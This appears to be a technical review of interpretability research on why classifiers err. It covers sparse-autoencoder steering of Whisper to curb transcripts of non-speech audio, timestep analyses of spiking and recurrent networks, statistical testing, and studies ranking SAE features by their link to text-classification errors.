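| | Whisper unchanged | SAE inserted, no steering | Raw activations steered | SAE features steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections, MUSAN (noises) | 33% | 31% | 20% | 12% |
| False detections, FSD50K (sound events) | 27% | 24% | 15% | 9% |
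| False detections, WHAM | 51% | 36% | 32% | 14% |
| WER on speech | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

SAE steering reduced false detections by about 70% on average across the three datasets, from a rounded 37% to 11%. But about a quarter of that improvement came from inserting the SAE without steering, which removes only the reconstruction error e. On WHAM, this step alone lowered the rate by 15 percentage points. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues leave this effect for further study. Some false detections evidently depended on a part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct.

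Tripling the steering strength nearly eliminated false detections but raised the WER to 98.4%. A recogniser that can no longer transcribe speech makes few false detections, so the two measures need to be read together.

### The follow-up on two sizes of Whisper

The study by Aparin, Popov and colleagues, from June 2026, is a follow-up that uses the same kind of SAE on Whisper small and large-v3. The procedure was as follows:

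1. Count a non-speech recording as a false detection if Whisper's default filter would let its text through.
2. Average each feature's activation over the frames in which it is active.
3. Train a logistic regression on these averages to predict false detections.
4. Select the features with the largest weights of either sign: 25 for the small model and 10 for the large one.
5. On new recordings, shift each selected feature in every frame by a multiple of its average activation, downwards if it predicts false detections and upwards if it predicts rejection.
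6. Decode the result and pass it to the rest of the network.

The averaging in step 2 discards much of the timing. A feature with activation 2 in a single frame gets the same value as one with activation 2 in all 1,500 frames, so a click and a steady hum can look alike. (Comparing features at each timestep would avoid this.)

The researchers averaged the raw activations over all frames and subtracted the mean for false detections from the mean for correct rejections. They then added a multiple of this difference to every frame. The next table shows the best results for each method, with the character error rate (CER) for Chinese speech.

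| Model and steering | False detections | WER, clear English | WER, harder English | CER, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 21.96% |
| Small, raw activations in three layers | 40.60% | 4.98% | 10.76% | 62.38% |
| Small, SAE features in the last layer | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3, raw activations in the last layer | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 5.62% |
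| Large-v3, SAE features in the last layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
| Large-v3, SAE features in two layers | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

SAE steering prevented far more false detections than raw steering did. It made the small model only slightly worse at recognising English. For large-v3, the setting with the lowest false detection rate nearly doubled the word error rate (WER). Steering only the last layer kept the WER close to normal, with a false detection rate less than two points higher.

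The results were much worse for Chinese speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues attribute this partly to the SAEs, which were not trained on Chinese. But inserting an SAE into the small model without steering raised the Chinese error rate to only about 30%, averaged over layers, while steering in the last layer raised it to 79%. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from steering, which may make the model more likely to reject unfamiliar speech as well as noise.

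The false-detection rates may also overstate how often Whisper hallucinates, because step 1 doesn't check whether it wrote anything. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of street sounds, this rule counts 96% of recordings as false detections by large-v3. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) counted actual transcripts and found them for 76% of recordings in the same dataset. The two studies may also differ in other settings, but Whisper may never have written a word in some of the "hallucinations" counted as prevented.

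### Whether the selected features are the mechanism

The follow-up also tested how well each kind of representation predicts false detections. Averaged over layers, linear classifiers on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.76 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for classifiers on SAE features. The encoder's output thus contains information about the coming error before the decoder produces any text, and the classifiers can extract it about equally well from raw activations and SAE features.

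Whisper may not use this information, even though it is present in the activations. Barański and colleagues found that false-detection rates vary with recording length, and the amount of silent padding also varies with length. A classifier could therefore score above chance by reading the amount of padding from the activations. It would find real features for silence, and could give them large weights even if the decoder ignored them.

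Steering is better evidence, because it changes Whisper's decision. But the comparison with raw steering shows less about SAE features than it seems to. The SAE's decoder is linear, so shifting the selected features changes the reconstruction x̂ to

x̂ + α(s₁z̄₁d₁ + s₂z̄₂d₂ + … + sₖz̄ₖdₖ)

where α is the strength, s is +1 or −1, and z̄ is a feature's average activation. The term after x̂ is the same for every frame of every recording. SAE steering is therefore raw steering along a different vector, together with the loss of e. Its better results show that the classifier and the dictionary found a more effective direction than the difference of means, but not that Whisper computes with these features. Adding the same vector to the original activations, with e kept, would separate the two effects.

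The raw baseline can be a poor choice of direction. In *AudioSAE*, a vector computed from the WHAM recordings raised false detections on WHAM itself from 51% to 57%.

The fixed shift also activates features that were absent from the recording, and it can push others below zero, which never happens in normal use. Aparin, Popov and colleagues also tried multiplying each feature instead, which leaves inactive features at zero. When only a few features were changed, this reduced the small model's false detections less than the fixed shift did. Part of the fixed shift's benefit may therefore come from activating features that indicate non-speech and that the recording did not activate. That would be consistent with the model having lost evidence of non-speech, but the shift could equally be overriding an error with some other cause.

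As in Mei and Ma's experiment, changing features in both directions at once leaves open whether wrong-class activation or lost evidence caused the errors. Steering only the lowered features, and then only the raised ones, would be an easy way to compare the two accounts. A control with randomly chosen features is also missing. It would matter here, because steering the small model's first layer brought false detections down to 0.89% while the WER on clear English rose to 124%. (Added words can take the rate above 100%.)

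Work on the decoder suggests that an SAE is not necessary for large reductions. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala collected raw decoder activations on non-speech recordings that Whisper transcribed and on others that it correctly rejected. They paired the two groups, subtracted one from the other, and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which these differences were largest. While Whisper ran, they removed the activations' component along those directions. For a single direction v of length 1, this means replacing the activation h with

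h − (h·v)v

The change depends on how much of the direction is present, unlike a fixed shift. In large-v3, removing four directions in one layer lowered the share of UrbanSound8K recordings that produced text from 76.08% to 0.87%. Across three models and three datasets, the average share fell from 31.31% to 2.44%.

This treatment also made Whisper reject more real speech. On a validation set, the large model discarded 9.69% of speech recordings. Applying the treatment only when the original no-speech probability was at least 0.05 reduced that to 1.85%, and the average rate of false transcripts was then 3.74%.

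These numbers are not directly comparable with those for SAE steering because the layers, method and definition of an error all differ. They do show that the weak results of raw steering in the encoder do not reflect a general limit of raw activations. The follow-up also cites the Calm-Whisper study, which silenced a few attention heads in the decoder of large-v3 and reduced false detections on UrbanSound8K to 24%. This suggests that the decoder can still prevent errors that may start in the encoder's features.

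### Seven audio encoders under corruption

None of these experiments compares a clean recording with a corrupted version of it. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues) comes closer. It applies controlled corruptions to the inputs of seven audio encoders, including Whisper-S, and examines the encoders with SAEs and with sparse transcoders that predict each layer from the previous one.

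The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer. In Whisper-S, however, Batra and colleagues found no "class-monosemantic routing", which presumably means paths between layers made of features that are each specific to one class. Across all layer pairs, the correlation between explained variance and how class-specific the features were was only 0.123.

The two results are compatible because a transcoder, like an SAE, can score well by capturing one dominant component of the activations. If loudness accounted for 99.8% of the variance in a layer, a transcoder that predicted only loudness would score 0.998 and carry no information about classes. Each transformer layer also adds its result to its input, so neighbouring layers are similar and a transcoder can predict much of the next layer by copying the current one.

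A transcoder may even predict a network's output well by using features that the network does not have. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on interpretability, gives an example in which the original model only takes the absolute value of each input number. If one input occurs often enough in the training data, the transcoder learns a feature that recognises it and produces the memorised answer. This answer matches the model's output, although the model has no such feature.

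When the audio was corrupted, the overall direction of Whisper-S's activation vectors hardly changed, but the SAE features that mattered to a classifier stopped being active, and the classification score dropped more than it did for any other encoder. The errors are easier to explain by a loss of evidence for the true class than by other features outweighing true-class features that stay intact.

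A vector can keep nearly the same direction and still lose the features that identify a class, if those features make up a small part of it. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 that all sounds share and a perpendicular component of length 1 that identifies the class. Removing the second component leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.995. A measure of overall stability would show almost no change, even though the evidence for the class is gone.

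Batra and colleagues do not show that the missing features caused individual misclassifications. Showing this would require restoring the features to their clean values. The test would be easiest in CLAP-HTSAT, a counterpart of CLIP for sound, where the evidence for a label is concentrated in about eight SAE features on average. The speech encoders spread the evidence over more features, many of which respond to several classes, so restoring only the top-ranked features might not correct the error.

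## Spiking and recurrent classifiers compared across neurons and timesteps

Whisper's encoder processes all the frames of a recording in one pass. A recurrent network instead updates the same neurons repeatedly, and each update depends on the one before. Many recurrent classifiers can give a label after every update, so researchers can see when an error appears and which neurons changed beforehand.

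Spiking networks also compute over time. Their neurons send each other all-or-nothing signals called spikes, much as nerve cells do. A typical model neuron keeps a running total of its input, called the membrane potential, and part of it leaks away at every step. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron spikes and the total drops.

A network's activity on one input can be written as a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each timestep. In this section, a timestep is a step of the network's computation unless otherwise stated. In a spiking network, each cell is usually 1 or 0. The table leaves out membrane potentials, so a neuron just short of its threshold looks the same as one that received no input. With an SAE, the rows would be features, but the comparison would work the same way.

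### Three groups of inputs

Suppose a network labels some cats "dog". To find out what differs in these errors, researchers can compare them with two groups of correctly classified inputs:

1. Record the table for cats labelled "dog" (the errors), cats labelled "cat" and dogs labelled "dog".
2. Average each cell over the inputs in each group.
3. Subtract the averages for correct cats from those for correct dogs. This shows which neurons are more active for which class, and at which steps.
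4. Subtract the averages for correct cats from those for the errors.
5. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

Here, a dog neuron is one that is more active on correct dogs than on correct cats, whatever its effect on the score. The accounts of an error predict different averages, as in this invented example:

| Average activity | Correct cats | Correct dogs | Errors from wrong-class activation | Errors from lost evidence | Errors from wrong weighing |
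|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat neuron | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Dog neuron | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If later layers weigh the evidence wrongly, the misclassified cats look like correctly classified cats at this layer. If they look like correctly classified dogs in both rows, either both kinds of change occurred or the pictures themselves resemble dogs. When the other rows are SAE features, the reconstruction error needs its own row.

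The correctly classified dogs are necessary because a neuron that is more active in the errors might respond to graininess rather than to dogs. Half of the correctly classified cats should be used for step 3 and the other half for step 4. Otherwise, a neuron that happened to be very active in the sample of cats would count as a cat neuron and would also seem weaker in the errors.

In a recurrent network, an error can begin as lost evidence and later look like wrong-class activation. Suppose a cat neuron and a dog neuron inhibit each other. At every step, each neuron's new activation is 1.5 times its previous activation minus the other neuron's previous activation, kept between 0 and 1. A corruption lowers the cat neuron's starting value from 1 to 0.3 but does not affect the dog neuron's.

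| Step | Cat neuron, clean | Dog neuron, clean | Cat neuron, corrupted | Dog neuron, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Step 1 shows that the corruption changed only the cat neuron, and the later changes followed from the way the two neurons interact. By step 5, the dog neuron is at 0.9, compared with 0 in the clean run, so someone who looked only at the last step would conclude that the error involved strong wrong-class activation.

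### Averages that mislead

Averaging over all of a network's errors can hide changes in a neuron's activity. A neuron that responds to dogs might be 0.5 more active than usual when a cat is labelled "dog", and 0.5 less active when a dog is labelled "cat". If the two errors are equally common, the average difference is zero. Each pair of true and predicted classes therefore needs its own comparison, though each comparison may then include few errors.

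Misclassified inputs also tend to be harder, for example noisier or less typical. A neuron that responds to noise will then differ between the groups even if it doesn't affect the label. Comparing each error with a correctly classified cat at the same severity of corruption reduces this problem. Ideally, the two also have similar clean margins, since Mei and Ma found that the clean margin predicted which prompts would fail. Where clean pairs exist, researchers can compare how much each input changed instead of how active its neurons are.

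Differences in spike timing can also make the table misleading. If a neuron spikes at step 10 on correct inputs and at step 12 on errors, the table shows a loss at step 10 and a gain at step 12, although the neuron only responded later. If the delay varies, averaging spreads out the peak. For example, if the neuron spikes once in each of five errors, at steps 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, its average activity is 0.2 at each of those steps, which looks like a weak response. Aligning recordings to the start of the spoken word helps, as does aligning the steps to the moment when the predicted label changes.

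Finally, an average may describe none of the errors. If half of them come from a dog neuron that rose by 0.6 and half from a cat neuron that fell by 0.6, the average shows the dog neuron rising by 0.3 and the cat neuron falling by 0.3. Plotting the individual errors, or clustering them before averaging, would reveal the two types.

### Testing 50,000 differences

Comparing 1,000 neurons at 50 timesteps requires 50,000 tests. At the 5% level, about 2,500 will look significant even if the groups do not differ. These false positives can form convincing patterns, because a neuron's activity at one step often resembles its activity at the next, so a chance difference may continue for several steps.

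The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that a cell counts as significant only at a level of one in a million. This is stricter than necessary when many cells rise and fall together. A permutation test takes such relations into account:

1. Divide the real difference in each cell by its standard error, so that noisy cells do not dominate.
2. Shuffle the labels "error" and "correct cat" among the inputs, keeping the group sizes the same.
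3. Recalculate the whole table of differences and note the largest one, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Count a real difference as significant if it is larger than the noted value in at least 95% of the shuffles.

The chance of any false positive in the whole table is then about 5%. Each shuffle moves an input's table as a unit, which preserves the relations between cells. The method also takes less computation than a separate permutation test for each cell, which would need at least a million shuffles to reach a significance level of one in a million.

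The test requires inputs that are exchangeable between groups. Corrupted copies of the same photograph are not independent, so the shuffle should keep them together. The groups also can't be very small. Six inputs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so no p-value can fall below 5%. A significant difference may still come from unequal difficulty or timing, which shuffling does not correct.

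### Eight steps of a spiking speech recogniser

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikCTU*, tracked the step-by-step predictions of a spiking network that recognises single spoken words. The network converts the whole recording into a fixed memory, then reads that memory several times with attention. After each reading, it updates a state of 96 neurons that are either on or off, and gives a prediction. Later steps therefore don't correspond to later parts of the recording, so a word that starts late doesn't shift the columns of the table.

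Li and colleagues trained separate versions for three collections of recordings: Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD), Spiking Speech Commands (SSC) and Google Speech Commands (GSC). SSC and GSC each have 35 classes.

| | SHD | SSC | GSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Neurons on at the first step | 29.8% | 23.6% | 33.6% |
| Neurons on at the last step | 41.0% | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| Neurons that switch between steps 1 and 2 | 14.1% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
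| Accuracy at the first step | 95.6% | 75.2% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy at the last step | 96.6% | 81.6% | 96.0% |
| Recordings that go from wrong to right | 1.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Recordings that go from right to wrong | 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

On SSC, most of the gain in accuracy comes at step 2, but about 15% of the neurons still switch at every later step, so the network keeps computing.

The gain between the first and last steps overstates the benefit of the extra steps. Training gave later predictions more weight, so the first prediction is worse than it could be. A network that Li and colleagues trained to use only one step reached 79.98% on SSC, 1.76 points below the full eight-step model.

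The last two rows also show that most final errors were already present at the first step. On SSC, about 3,740 recordings were wrong at the last step, and 624 of those (about one in six) had started right. The share is similar on SHD (16%) and GSC (21%). Training may have contributed to this pattern, because it penalised the network for moving away from a correct first answer.

(Li and colleagues write that 3,493 SSC recordings never reach the correct class. But the accuracies at the first and last steps imply that about 375 of these were right at both and wrong at some point between.)

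For one SSC recording, the network's prediction starts wrong, becomes right, turns wrong again and then settles on the right word, while the probability of that word rises from 0.160 to 0.751. The network corrected its prediction on 1,933 SSC recordings, and 218 of them followed a back-and-forth path like this one. The probability alone doesn't show whether the evidence for the right word grew or the evidence for a competing word shrank.

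A correct prediction can also become wrong. In one example, the network's attention is concentrated near 400 milliseconds at the first step, and the prediction is correct. The attention then spreads out, the prediction becomes wrong, and the network's certainty recovers to between 0.8 and 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that later steps can reinforce a competing class. This resembles the example of the two neurons that inhibit each other, where a small early loss grew into strong activity for the wrong class. However, Li and colleagues did not sort the neurons by class, so it's unknown whether evidence for the competing class grew or evidence for the correct word faded.

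How much the network changes is a poor guide to whether its answers get better or worse. About 19% of the neurons switched in updates that turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with 15% in updates that left correctness unchanged. Attention shifted almost equally in recordings where the network corrected its answer and in those where it went from right to wrong, and the size of the shift correlated at only 0.07 with the immediate change in the margin.

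The design of this network would permit a much more exact analysis. The class scores at step t are a fixed base prediction plus a correction averaged over the steps so far, and the correction is linear in the 96 neurons. The margin at step t is therefore

m = base margin + (α/t) × (sum of uⱼ over all spikes up to step t) + constant

where α is a learned scale and uⱼ is neuron j's weight for the wrong class minus its weight for the true class. Every spike thus adds a known amount to the margin, and the neuron-by-timestep table becomes a table of contributions. (At full depth, the network's final output also mixes the scores from different steps, with weights that depend on the recording.)

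Li and colleagues do not report this decomposition. It would show whether the base prediction, which comes from the memory rather than these neurons, already favours the wrong word in the many errors present from the first step. Comparing errors by class pair would be harder, because 35 classes allow 1,190 kinds of error, which leaves about three SSC errors for each. It would probably work only for words that the network often confuses.

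### A 2 read as a 3

*Making a Spiking Net Work* (Stratton, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of an error in an older spiking network that was explained through active features. The network's layer of feature neurons was trained on handwritten digits without labels. A connection strengthened when one neuron spiked just before the other, so each feature neuron came to respond to a common pattern of pixels. A separate output layer then learned to identify the digit. The network keeps no membrane potential from one step to the next, so its table shows little of interest along the time axis.

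To see how the network represented a digit, Stratton and colleagues added up the connection weights of all the feature neurons that spiked. In a network where every feature neuron was connected to the whole image, the summed weights for an unusual, uncorrupted 2 with a long tail looked like a 3, and the network classified the digit as a 3.

The network may have misclassified the digit because its training data contained almost no such tails and it had no feature for them. The tail may also have pushed the rest of the digit off-centre, where it matched the features for 3 better.

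Two other versions of the network classified the 2 correctly, although neither could reproduce its tail. One connected each feature neuron to a few scattered pixels, and the other connected each to a region of 10 by 10 pixels. The missing tail was therefore not enough to cause the error, so the match with the features for 3 is a more likely cause. The missing tail is like an SAE's reconstruction error, but it cannot affect the label directly because the output neurons receive only the feature neurons' spikes.

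This is a plausible case of wrong-class activation, but the evidence is a single image and the comparison changes the whole network. Stratton and colleagues did not measure whether the features for 2 were weaker than on an ordinary 2. Moving the digit back to the centre without removing its tail would test their second reason directly.

### Neurons that are active together

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), which Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) introduced, inspired Li and colleagues' network. It too examines a fixed input repeatedly, in steps called ticks, but its neurons have graded activations. Each neuron has a small network of its own that computes its next activation from its recent inputs. At every tick, the CTM records:

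- the recent inputs of every neuron
- the activations of every neuron at all ticks so far
- the synchronisation of selected pairs of neurons
- the parts of the image that it attends to
- a score for each class, and a certainty between 0 and 1

The synchronisation of two neurons is the sum of the products of their activations over all ticks, with a scaling factor. If both neurons have activations 1, 0, 1, 0 over four ticks, the sum before scaling is 2. If the second neuron instead has 0, 1, 0, 1, the sum is 0, although each neuron is still active half the time. The class scores depend only on these synchronisation values. Darlow and colleagues first tried using the activations at a single tick, but the neurons oscillated and the model's behaviour was unstable.

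The neuron-by-timestep comparison can fail completely here. If the two neurons start oscillating at random points in their cycle on different images, each has an average activation of 0.5 at every tick, whether or not they are active together. An error caused by a loss of synchronisation would therefore not show up in the averaged table. To detect it, researchers would have to average the product of the two activations for each pair of neurons. Since the scores are linear in the synchronisation values, the margin is an exact sum over pairs, just as it is a sum over features at the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

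A CTM can learn to give recent ticks more weight, but in the ImageNet model only 3 of the 8,196 output pairs did so to any meaningful degree. For the other pairs, synchronisation depends on whether the two neurons are active together, so shuffling the ticks in the same way for both neurons would not change it.

The ImageNet model runs for 50 ticks. It reaches a certainty of 0.8 on most images in fewer than 10 ticks but takes far longer on some, so the same tick may come after the decision on one image and before it on another. Before it decides, the model can pass through wrong answers with low certainty. Darlow and colleagues found that averaging the scores over all ticks gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. They did not identify which neuron pairs produce the wrong answers.

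### Patching one timestep

A difference between groups shows when activity departs from normal, and patching can test whether the departure matters. In the example of the two inhibiting neurons, restoring the cat neuron to its clean value at step 1 corrects the label, while restoring the dog neuron has no effect because it still has its clean value. At step 2, restoring the dog neuron alone also corrects the label, because the cat neuron, at 0.05, then has no competitor and slowly grows. A patch at step 2 could therefore make wrong-class activation look like the cause of an error that began as lost evidence, so it's worth patching the earliest steps too.

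In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) apply activation patching, attention analysis and SAEs to transformers that classify time series. They examine the causal roles of individual attention heads and timesteps (points in the input series). The transformer processes all the points in one pass, so patching one timestep tests where in the series the evidence lies, not when the network reached its decision.

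When a correctly classified series and a misclassified one are different recordings, patching from the first into the second transfers everything that differs between them at that point, including evidence for the true class that the misclassified series may never have contained. A corrected label shows that this evidence was sufficient, but not that the misclassified series had lost it. Patches from other correctly classified series, and from series of other classes, would help show how specific the effect is.

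*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) avoids most of this problem in text generation by comparing two runs of a language model on the same prompt, one that ends in a correct answer and one that ends in a false statement. At a chosen layer and step, it replaces the activation in one run with the activation from the other and lets the model continue. It patches in both directions, and two controls test whether any correct-looking activation, or any change at all, would have the same effect. Because both runs have the same input, they are almost as good as a clean pair. Most image classifiers give the same output each time for the same image, so using this method on them would require a source of randomness, such as noisy neurons.

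### SAEs across timesteps

An SAE applied to each step separately can miss patterns that exist only over time. Suppose pitch rises in one word and falls in another. The SAE may have one feature for high pitch and one for low pitch, both active in each word. Their order distinguishes the words, but no single feature represents "rising". If the network detects the rise and stores the result in its state, the SAE can find it from a single step, but not if the information is only in the relation between steps, as with the CTM's synchronisation.

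An SAE's sparsity can also hide weak evidence that a network accumulates over time. Suppose a direction that favours "dog" has an activation of 0.2 at each of ten timesteps, and the SAE ignores anything below 0.3. The dog feature never appears, but the network accumulates a total of 2.0. The missing activity is in the reconstruction error at every step, where it may look like harmless noise.

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that forecasts time series. Each SAE input was the activation for one patch of 16 consecutive time points. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold changed the forecasts by only about 0.03 standard deviations on average. Yıldırım concludes that the model forecasts well without relying on strong superposition. The result may also mean that the important patterns extend over several patches, although attention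 had already mixed some information from other patches into each activation. Also, the most active features are not necessarily the most influential.

Temporal SAEs use neighbouring timesteps in one of two ways. Some take the activations from a window of several consecutive timesteps as a single input, so each feature's direction has a value for every neuron at every timestep in the window. Such an SAE can have one feature for a rising pitch, and it can detect weak evidence that persists across the window. But its input is several times larger, and it may learn a separate copy of the same pattern for each position in the window.

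Others still process one step at a time but add a penalty to training when a feature's activation changes between steps, for example

μ × sum over features of (activation at step t − activation at step t − 1)²

where μ sets the strength. This favours features that stay active for a while, such as the identity of a word. It discourages features for brief events, and it can blur the step at which a network switches from "cat" to "dog". For locating the start of an error, an SAE that takes several steps as its input is probably the better choice.

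## Text classifiers and features that correlate with errors

Language models can also classify text, for example by sorting news articles into topics. Like the ordinary ImageNet photographs in the earlier experiments, a misclassified article usually has no clean version to compare it with, so researchers look for SAE features that are active more often in errors than in correct classifications. The experiments below use text without added noise, and several also test whether changing a feature changes the model's answer.

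### Ranking features by the errors they accompany

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, an interactive tool for finding features that correlate with errors. Its example is BERT, a small language model, sorting AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The layer examined has 768 activations per token. A TopK SAE turns these into 6,144 features, 8 of which are active on any token.

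SAEfarer counts a feature as active in an article if it activates on at least one token. For each feature, it builds a confusion matrix (a table of true against predicted classes) from the articles in which the feature is active. The user picks a cell of the matrix, such as Sci/Tech articles misclassified as Business, and the tool ranks the features by the share of their articles that fall into that cell. It can also rank them by overall error rate, or by all errors with a given predicted label.

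One example is a feature that correlates with the model mislabelling Sci/Tech articles as Business. The tool compares the articles that activate this feature with the whole dataset, which can show whether the model makes more errors on them and which classes it confuses. A plot of the predicted probabilities against the feature's activation also shows whether Business becomes more likely as the activation increases.

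The ranking does not include this comparison, so it can put features in a misleading order. In an invented example, a feature for computers is active in 1,000 articles, all Sci/Tech, and the model labels 80 of these Business. A feature for profits is active in 950 Business articles, which the model labels correctly, and in 50 Sci/Tech articles, which it labels Business because of this feature. The computer feature ranks higher because the model mislabels 8% of its articles, compared with 5% for the profit feature, even if 8% is the model's normal error rate on Sci/Tech articles. Counting only Sci/Tech articles would reverse the order, because the rate would stay at 8% for the computer feature but rise to 100% for the profit feature.

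The ranking also ignores activation strength, although weak activations are often less specific. For example, a feature for the Space Shuttle is weakly active on the word "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Strong activations can also accompany errors. One of the strongest activations of a feature for nuclear weapons is on an article with the words "using 'em as weapons". The model labelled this article World, although its true label is Business. This could be wrong-class activation, but the tool doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on the feature.

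### A correlation without a cause

Even a fair comparison can single out a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 Sci/Tech articles are about companies. These resemble business news, so the model labels 30% of them Business, compared with 2% of the others. One feature responds to the abbreviation "Inc.", but later layers don't use that feature. The table shows how many Sci/Tech articles the model labels Business.

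| | "Inc." feature active | "Inc." feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about companies | 45 of 150 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Other articles | 1 of 50 (2%) | 15 of 750 (2%) |
| All Sci/Tech articles | 46 of 200 (23%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |

The model mislabels 23% of the articles with the "Inc." feature, compared with 7.6% of all Sci/Tech articles, only because "Inc." is common in articles that are hard to classify for another reason. The feature makes no difference to the error rate among the hard articles or among the rest, and setting it to zero would not correct any of the 46 errors.

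Splitting the articles by subject exposes this, but researchers seldom know in advance what makes an input hard. An intervention doesn't require that knowledge. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlations, not causal effects.

### How well activations predict ablations

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions about a model, data on its activations and outputs do not determine what an intervention will do. In the paper's simplest example, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first has no effect on it.

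To see how much this matters in practice, they tested four language models, with one SAE each, on eleven tasks such as naming the language of a country. They measured the log-probability of the right answer, so their results concern the effects of features in general, not errors in particular. To ablate a feature, they set its activation to zero at every token except the first, kept the reconstruction error e, and ran the rest of the model.

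They compared five scores that use only activations and outputs:

- the correlation between a feature's average activation and the output
- a rank test between prompts with high and low outputs
- the difference in average activation between the same two groups
- the coefficient of a linear probe, which fits a line to the output and the strength of the feature's direction at the last token
- FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for dependence between features

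A sixth score uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablation directly. For each score, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task and ablated them together on new prompts. The table gives the average size of the effect, in standard deviations of the log-probability, calculated from their published differences.

| Score used to choose the features | Average effect of ablation |
|---|---|
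| Gradient estimate | 1.07 |
| FDFI | 0.58 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.35 |
| Rank test | 0.14 |
| Correlation | 0.12 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 |

The gradient estimate beat correlation, the rank test and the probe in all 28 combinations of model and task. Its lead over FDFI is less certain, because the confidence interval includes zero when it allows for variation between tasks. The averages also depend heavily on one model, Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference in average activation did as well as the gradient estimate.

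Guo and colleagues checked whether the gradient and the probe predicted the direction in which ablating a single feature would change the output. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%.

The probe's result is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe often predicts zero, so the result does not mean that it usually predicts the opposite of what happens.

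### Features that are silent at the last token

Suppose a feature for Turkey is active on the second word of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and nowhere else. Attention in later layers copies the information to the last token, where the model predicts the language. Ablating the feature removes the information before the model copies it, so the answer can change. But the probe uses only the last token, where the feature was already zero, so it predicts that the ablation will have no effect.

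Among the features FDFI had selected for each task, Guo and colleagues found 548 feature-task pairs with a non-negligible gradient estimate. In 213 of these, the probe's prediction was negligible because the feature was never active at the last token. In another four, it was negligible for other reasons. In the remaining 331, the probe and the gradient agreed on the sign 217 times (66%), which is better than chance but not good enough to decide which features to change.

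Averaging over all the tokens almost removes the blind spot. SAEfarer also avoids it, by counting a feature that is active on any token. Probes that used averages over all the tokens still predicted the effect of ablation poorly. They typically overstated it by a factor of 3 to 18, and the sign of their predictions disagreed with the gradient estimate in 16% to 54% of cases.

Gradients are also limited because they describe small changes. Guo and colleagues found that gradients became inaccurate for most features under very strong steering. For an error, the gradient should be that of the margin between the right answer and the model's wrong answer, because a feature can lower the probability of the right answer without favouring the wrong one.

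### Suspected features in multiple-choice questions

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested error-predicting features by changing them. They used two language models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A model's answer is the letter with the highest score, so the task is a kind of text classification, although the meaning of each letter changes from question to question.

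SAE features at the last token of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. Many of these features could have been predictive because of the format of the questions, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. They discarded features that depended strongly on the wording, the answer order, the letter of the right answer, or the subject and length of the text. They then chose 55 of the remaining features that had a consistent or large direct effect on the scores of the answer letters.

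They changed one feature at a time, setting it to zero or its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The next table combines changes to the question tokens and the answer-option tokens. The control features are random ones that were active on the test questions.

| | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
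| Wrong answers corrected | 35 | 8 |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Right answers made wrong | 36 | 13 |

The selected features corrected about three times as large a share of wrong answers as random features did, but they also changed just as many right answers to wrong ones. Their effects often changed direction when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than the mechanism of the errors.

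The experiment's design partly explains the low correction rate. If a feature favours the wrong answer, only lowering it should help, yet three of the five interventions raise it. In over 90% of the errors, the model also gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the right one and implies a margin of at least 0.85. An average change of 0.187 is too small to reverse such a decision. Several features together might also cause an error, as with the three equal neurons in the earlier example.

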